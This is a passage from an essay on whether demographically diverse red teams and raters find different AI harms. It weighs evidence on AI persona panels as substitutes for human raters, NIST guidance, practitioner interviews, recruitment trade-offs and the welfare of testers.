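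Part of the remaining variation is random because people don't always give the same answer twice. But when a related survey repeated its questions about four weeks later, about 61% of the variation was stable, so randomness explains only some of the failure. The survey didn't cover ratings of AI outputs, but harm ratings show a similar pattern. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on DICES and two other datasets. The models predicted individual verdicts with 58.7% accuracy from the text alone and at most 58.9% when also given the rater's demographics.

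But a developer usually needs a panel's overall verdict, not each member's. When Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated a text, demographic information helped more, reducing the typical error in the predicted share of people who would flag the text from about 44 percentage points to 36. They attribute this to individual quirks cancelling out, as they do in a large panel's vote.

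Some of the gain may come simply from variation in the model's answers. A model given only the text will tend to predict the same "yes" or "no" for every rater, so its average will be close to 0% or 100%. Any detail that varies its answers might bring the average closer to that of a divided panel. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) describes a control for this, in which earlier researchers gave models "placebo" details, such as a person's favourite planet or house number. If those improve predictions as much as ethnicity does, the model isn't using what it has learned about ethnic groups.

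The best evidence in favour of model raters comes from asking models directly for a group's average judgment. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 people from each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's verdicts.

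A panel of three to five people is easy to match because its estimates are imprecise. If 40% of women would call a comment toxic, the share among three randomly chosen women will typically be off by about 28 percentage points, compared with 22 among five women and 10 among 25. A developer who can afford only three raters might do better with the model, but one who can afford 25 probably wouldn't. Asking the model 25 times doesn't help much, because its answers barely change.

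The models' errors also grew as groups became narrower and were generally larger for less common groups, which is where a diverse panel matters most. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues conclude that human raters remain necessary for such groups, and wherever affected people should have a say.

### Stereotypes and shared blind spots

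A persona can contain only what the model has learned about a group, and much of that may come from people outside it. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), compared how 193 people and five openly available models characterised 50 identity groups. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The gap between models and people was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline derived from variation in the human answers. For every model, the gap also differed between groups by more than a common fairness standard allows.

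That study measured stereotypes about groups, not ratings of AI outputs. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which models answered questions as members of a group, including what it is like to have a certain identity. The models' answers were closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. A developer who replaces evaluators from a group with these personas may mostly be collecting outsiders' opinions.

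Personas can also make a group look more uniform than it is. *StereoTales* (2026) cites a study of 3,200 people and 16 identities in which models understated the differences within groups even when they got the average right. This hides disagreements like the one among Black raters about the lynching-tree conversation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that artificial survey respondents can show demographic differences that real people don't, and that a fairness audit using such respondents could wrongly clear a biased system.

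The coverage formula assumes independent testers, but all the personas come from one model. If that model can't identify 30% of a system's harms, a thousand personas will still find at most 70%. The risk of missing harms is greatest when the same model writes the prompts, answers them and judges the answers, as GPT-4o did in the first PersonaTeaming experiment. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap between personas, but those models were probably trained on much of the same text.

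### A fair comparison with human panels

To test whether personas can replace people in finding harms, a developer could add persona panels to the experiment with Ghanaians and Americans:

1. Give the people and the personas the same instructions, with no list of harms to start from.
2. Run the same model with no persona and with placebo details, for the same number of prompts. If it finds just as many harms, the backgrounds add nothing.
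3. Have people from both countries judge the reports without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Compare which harms each panel found, and not only how many.

The fourth step needs a human benchmark, because even two panels of Ghanaians will find different harms. If those two panels share a quarter of their findings, and a panel of Ghanaian personas also shares about a quarter with each of them, the persona panel may be a reasonable substitute. If it shares only 5%, it is finding mostly different harms. Those findings could still be useful, but the persona panel wouldn't replace the Ghanaians.

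The developer should also compare the panels at equal cost. Personas can try far more prompts for the same money, so they might find more harms overall even if each prompt is less likely to reveal one. They might still miss the local harms that the developer wanted a mixed panel to find.

For ratings, the developer should use new outputs, since public datasets such as DICES may be in the models' training data. It could split each group's human raters in half and check whether the personas predict one half's ratings as well as the other half does. The personas should also do better than a forecast that gives every group the overall average. The developer has to report results separately for each group, because in Occhipinti and colleagues' study a nearly flat average hid gains for White raters and losses for Black raters.

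The size of the differences between groups matters as well as their direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had models replace people in a study of how accurate political headlines seemed. The models could reproduce the existence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how much it varied between groups. If a persona panel correctly predicts that women will object to a borderline picture more often than men but doubles the gap, it can still give the wrong verdict.

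## What do developers and regulators ask for, and does it fit the evidence?

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes technical standards, asks developers to use diverse testers. Its guidance is voluntary. The main document is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2024, NIST added a profile on generative AI, which produces text and pictures.

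The framework's list of recommended practices is in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). There and in the profile, the qualities NIST looks for depend on the job:

| People | What NIST looks for | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that inform decisions about risk | Varied demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds | Framework |
| People who work out how a system will be used | Varied demographics, subject knowledge and expertise in user experience | Framework |
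| People who regularly assess a system | Independence from its front-line developers | Framework |
| Red teams | Varied demographics and disciplines | Profile |
| Members of the public who give feedback | Relevant groups, such as demographic groups, subject experts or people with experience of generative AI | Profile |

The profile adds that red teams should know the subject they are testing and understand the society where people will use the system. None of these passages mentions languages or regions, although the case for recruiting by language is especially strong.

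According to the profile, diverse red teams "can be used to identify flaws" in the different settings where people will use a system. The profile cites no source for this claim, which is weaker than it may seem because any competent red team can find flaws.

The framework's reason for using diverse teams is that their members share ideas and assumptions more openly and so bring more problems to light. Sommers' findings on mixed juries are some evidence for this, but many red teamers work alone and so wouldn't benefit in the same way.

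NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which lists nine references for its advice on diverse teams. They include research on how innovative top management teams are, a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends hiring diverse teams to build less biased AI, and Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with machine-learning engineers. That experiment gives some support to mixing genders, but none to the idea that women or minorities write less biased programs. None of the nine titles mentions red teaming.

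### The order to remove references to diversity

The framework's wording may change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. The published text still included the request for demographically diverse teams in July 2026, and NIST's website described the revised version as "in progress" that August.

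NIST has already dropped similar language from another document. The final version of its digital identity guidelines, published in August 2025, does not contain the word "equity", which had appeared about 30 times or more in the first two drafts, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025).

It isn't clear how much the order will change the advice on testing. The order names the framework but not the profile, which contains the sentence about diverse red teams. NIST could delete every mention of demographics and still advise developers to find testers who understand the society where people will use the system. That advice fits the evidence at least as well as advice to seek demographic diversity. For example, a developer looking for people who knew about local beliefs could have recruited the Nigerian students who flagged the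 cat's eye.

Removing demographics altogether would still cause problems. A recruiter who doesn't know which harms to expect can't screen applicants for knowledge of them, and may have to use nationality or disability as a rough guide. The framework also asks organisations to document who took part in working out how a system will be used. If developers stop recording their testers' demographics, it will be even harder for researchers to learn whether those demographics matter.

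### Other rules and company practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which pose what the law calls systemic risk, to disclose how they tested them adversarially, as Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. These disclosures could help show whether diverse panels find different harms if developers reported who the testers were and which harms each of them found. Saying only that the red team was "diverse" would help little.

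Developers have differed on what makes a suitable tester. Google DeepMind's STAR project matched people to targets by race and gender, while Anthropic's early project hired crowdworkers and let them choose their own topics. Ren and colleagues interviewed practitioners in China, who mostly described recruiting for skill or occupation. One red-teaming company looked for unusually aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. A government project brought in an expert on risk and crisis management.

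Professional expertise can also leave gaps. A company building an AI therapist asked psychologists to help guide its training. They knew the standard questionnaires for assessing patients, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the same questions, so the team had to shorten the questionnaires. This suggests that even a panel of psychologists of varied ages and ethnicities should include potential users.

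The same interviews offer some support for the framework's request for independent assessors. One researcher said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests they will be, and become less creative. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the argument about blind spots, since two people who helped build the same model may overlook the same faults even if they grew up in different countries.

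### Which kinds of harm does it matter for?

A tester's background can affect the results only if it changes what she tries, how well she does it, or how someone judges the output. This is much more likely for some harms than for others:

| Kind of harm | How background could matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and insults | People may know the phrases aimed at their own group | In STAR, in-group raters flagged more hate speech, but in-group attackers had no clear advantage |
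| Breaches of local custom | Outsiders may never have heard of the custom | Student red teamers reported many, but no outsiders did the same work |
| Faults in a particular language | Testers need to speak it | Models misbehaved more in regional Asian languages, but culture and language weren't separated |
| Cyber-attacks | Mainly through the choice of scenarios | STAR's comparison didn't cover them |
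| Help with making weapons | Mainly through specialist knowledge | STAR's comparison didn't cover it |

In many cyber tests, a computer checks whether the attack worked, for instance by seeing whether the model has obtained a hidden password. The raters' backgrounds can't affect that result, but people still have to decide which attacks to test. A team of bank security specialists might test whether a model can break into a server but not whether it would help a man track his wife's phone. Someone who has worked in a women's refuge would be more likely to think of the second test. That person needn't be a woman, though most people with that experience probably are.

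Some cyber harms also depend on people's reactions. The profile lists phishing, which means tricking someone into revealing a password or sending money, among the abuses that red teamers should test. A program can count how many fraudulent messages a model writes, but it takes a Tamil speaker to judge whether a message in Tamil would fool anyone, and perhaps an elderly one to judge whether it would fool other elderly Tamil speakers.

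Two accounts of AI weather systems in Ren and colleagues' interviews show that a tester's age or background can affect how some problems are judged but not others. One red team got into a system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to it. Anyone could confirm that the sensors had stopped. Another red teamer said his team's survey of users found that older people were unlikely to trust the technology again after a single false alert. A young tester could easily have noticed the false alert but thought it a minor problem.

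Testing for biological or chemical weapons risks clearly requires people who know which steps are difficult and whether the model's answer would work. The profile recommends identifying relevant groups for this risk too, and its examples include subject experts. A mixture of chemists, biologists and people who understand how terrorists operate might find more than chemists alone. There is no obvious reason to expect the same from mixing testers from different ethnic groups with identical training, but that is a guess, because the experiments comparing demographic groups looked at other harms.

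### What happens to a finding?

Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on what it finds. Suppose a uniform panel finds 50 harms, all of which fit the developer's existing categories, and the developer fixes 80% of them, or 40. A mixed panel finds 45 harms that fit those categories and 20 that fit none of them. If the developer again fixes 80% of the harms that fit and ignores the rest, it fixes 36, four fewer than before, even though the mixed panel found 15 more harms.

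Ren and colleagues' interviews suggest several ways this could happen. Eleven people said red teaming began only after their organisation had built the product, sometimes just before release. Fixing a basic flaw at that stage is expensive and causes delays, so managers have a reason not to want to hear about it. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that they "needed to let the blue team win". The blue team is the group that defends the system.

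The team that had paused the weather sensors met similar resistance. Managers at first liked its invented disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. When the team showed how serious the flaws were, the managers ordered it to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which came from the system's basic design.

Other organisations limited what testers could report. The crisis-management expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the government's chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored a different set of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. In either place, reporting an unlucky omen or a condescending compliment would have fallen outside a tester's assignment. Recruiting more varied testers for such work would probably make little difference.

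An outside standard may make companies take test findings more seriously. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that early results didn't meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put the company under a lot of pressure. But standards can also encourage companies to do the minimum. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

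These accounts come from 17 people in one country, whom Ren and colleagues found through professional networks and referrals. The managers might have described the same events differently. The interviews show how findings can get lost but not how often they do, and nobody compared how managers handled reports from testers of different backgrounds.

Public red-teaming events are often open to a wide range of people, but they have a related limitation. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They argue that organisers let the public test systems that companies have already built but give them no direct say in systems still in development. A participant can report that a chatbot gave bad advice in Tamil, but it is too late for her to ask the developer to collect better Tamil data before training the model. Singh and colleagues still see a benefit in teaching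 people how AI systems fail, whether or not the developer uses the reports. They also point out that red teams in the military and in computer security often examine the organisation and its routines as well as the product.

NIST's profile suggests measuring how many recommendations from security checks an organisation carries out, and sharing test results with the people who can approve a release. A developer could extend the first suggestion to every kind of harm and publish separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar harms. If it fixed 80% of the familiar harms that testing found and none of the unfamiliar ones, fixing those would be more urgent than recruiting a more diverse panel.

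### Weighing the practical options

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between recruiting from many groups and recruiting several people from each of a few. Suppose it can recruit twelve testers and is worried about twelve groups. Each group has one morally relevant fact that 30% of its members and 1% of outsiders know. With one tester from each group, there is a 37% chance that somebody on the panel knows any given fact. With three testers from each of four groups, the chance is 69% for those groups' facts but only 11% for the other eight.

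On average, the panel with twelve groups would know 4.5 of the twelve facts and the panel with four groups would know 3.7, so broad recruitment is better if the developer has no idea where the harms are. If each of the four groups had two such facts instead of one, the panel with four groups would do better, with 6.4 of the 16 facts compared with 6.0. So a developer should concentrate on a few groups when it has good evidence that they face more of the risk, for instance because they will use the product most. The calculation also assumes that everyone reports what they know, which is less likely when a tester is the only member of her group.

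Matching testers to the group at risk, as STAR did, makes most sense for judging outputs. In-group raters don't always see more harm, though, so matching may not make a developer look stricter. There is less evidence for using matching to find harms, and matching requires the developer to know in advance which group is at risk.

Structured instructions are cheaper than recruiting diverse testers. If a developer already suspects that its model stereotypes Black women, it can tell any competent red teamer to check. But instructions cover only what their writers thought of. A reasonable compromise would be to assign testers targets for half of their time and let them search freely for the rest. The developer could then add the harms found in the free search to the next round's instructions, so that later testers wouldn't need the same background to look for them. NIST recommends keeping a record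 of the instructions, which would also help outsiders compare projects.

The profile also describes dividing the work so that members of the public write prompts and experts modify or check them. This could suit people who know about a harm but not how to make a chatbot produce it. A grandmother in Kano might supply an insult, and a professional red teamer might find the wording that gets past the model's safeguards. NIST says this may widen coverage but cites no experiment comparing it with either group working alone.

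More raters per output make a verdict less dependent on chance, but collecting 23 ratings for each of 1,000 outputs requires 23,000 ratings. A developer could instead collect three ratings for each output and 20 more only where the first three disagree. If they disagree about 100 outputs, the total is 5,000. However, three similar raters may all judge a harmful output safe, and it would then get no further ratings. The first three raters should therefore come from different groups where possible, and the developer should also collect the 20 extra ratings for a random sample of outputs on which the first three agree.

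Written reasons help most when raters disagree sharply. Having a third person arbitrate, as STAR did, is better than averaging the ratings because one rater may know something important that the other doesn't. But an arbitrator who has never heard of a particular stereotype may side with a rater who hasn't either. The developer can reduce this risk by letting the arbitrator look up the facts or ask somebody from the stereotyped group, and by keeping the rejected explanation on file.

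For a developer that already has a fairly varied panel, I think written reasons offer the most benefit for the effort of these options. They take a few minutes per disputed output and help separate disagreements caused by missed facts from those caused by different values. A developer whose testers all speak one language should first recruit people who speak its users' other languages.

### Speaking for a group

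A common objection to diverse panels is that a few recruits get treated as spokespeople for their whole group. Suppose a company hires one deaf tester and asks her whether deaf people will like a new feature. She may have grown up with sign language, while many of the company's users lost their hearing late in life and don't sign. She can't answer for them, but the company may treat her approval as theirs. If users later complain, the company can say it consulted the deaf community.

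NIST's Playbook calls a related problem "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people without giving them any real influence. It recommends being open about the purpose of the consultation, using staff trained in this kind of work, and involving people from the start of a project. These are sensible precautions, but openness alone doesn't give anyone influence. A company could be open about consulting deaf people and still ignore what they say. Ignoring them would be harder if the company had to publish what they reported and explain what it did about each report.

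It would also help to ask the deaf tester whether she had trouble with anything, which she knows, instead of whether deaf people would mind it, which requires her to guess about thousands of strangers. A survey could answer the second question better. Recruiting at least two or three people from a group would let the company see where they disagree, and would make each of them less conspicuous.

Another objection is that the hardest work falls on the people whom diversity is supposed to benefit. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies often treat AI ethics work as a low-status chore and give it to women or other underrepresented staff, sometimes as unpaid extra work that does little for their careers. Raising a concern can also be a personal risk for these staff, and a junior tester from a minority has even more reason to keep quiet than other junior testers. Ren and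 colleagues heard about one project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team.

One of the two women they interviewed described how her company changed the gender balance of a team that checked AI-generated pornography. The team was mostly men at first. Some found the work upsetting, and one who resigned said it had affected his sex life. Managers gradually replaced the men with women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to leave. This is a single account, but it shows that an employer can use demographics to decide who has to do unpleasant work, without believing that women are better at it. Matching testers to insults about their own group carries a similar danger, since the people most likely to recognise an insult are also the people it is meant to hurt. Kim and colleagues' participants became more distressed while doing such work,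 even with precautions.

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. One tester said staff had to look after their own mental health. NIST's profile recommends informed consent, payment, the right to withdraw, and checks on the wellbeing of people who handle violent or offensive material. The right to withdraw does little for testers who would lose their income by using it, so developers should offer them other work at the same pay. Developers should also ask testers which topics they are willing to test, rather than assign topics by identity.

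A developer can also reduce upsetting work. Once testers have explained a harm, as the disability experts did with demeaning pictures, outsiders can often use a written guideline to look for more examples. AI personas could produce variations of a known insult. People from the affected group would then spend less time rereading the same abuse and more time looking for harms that nobody has described.
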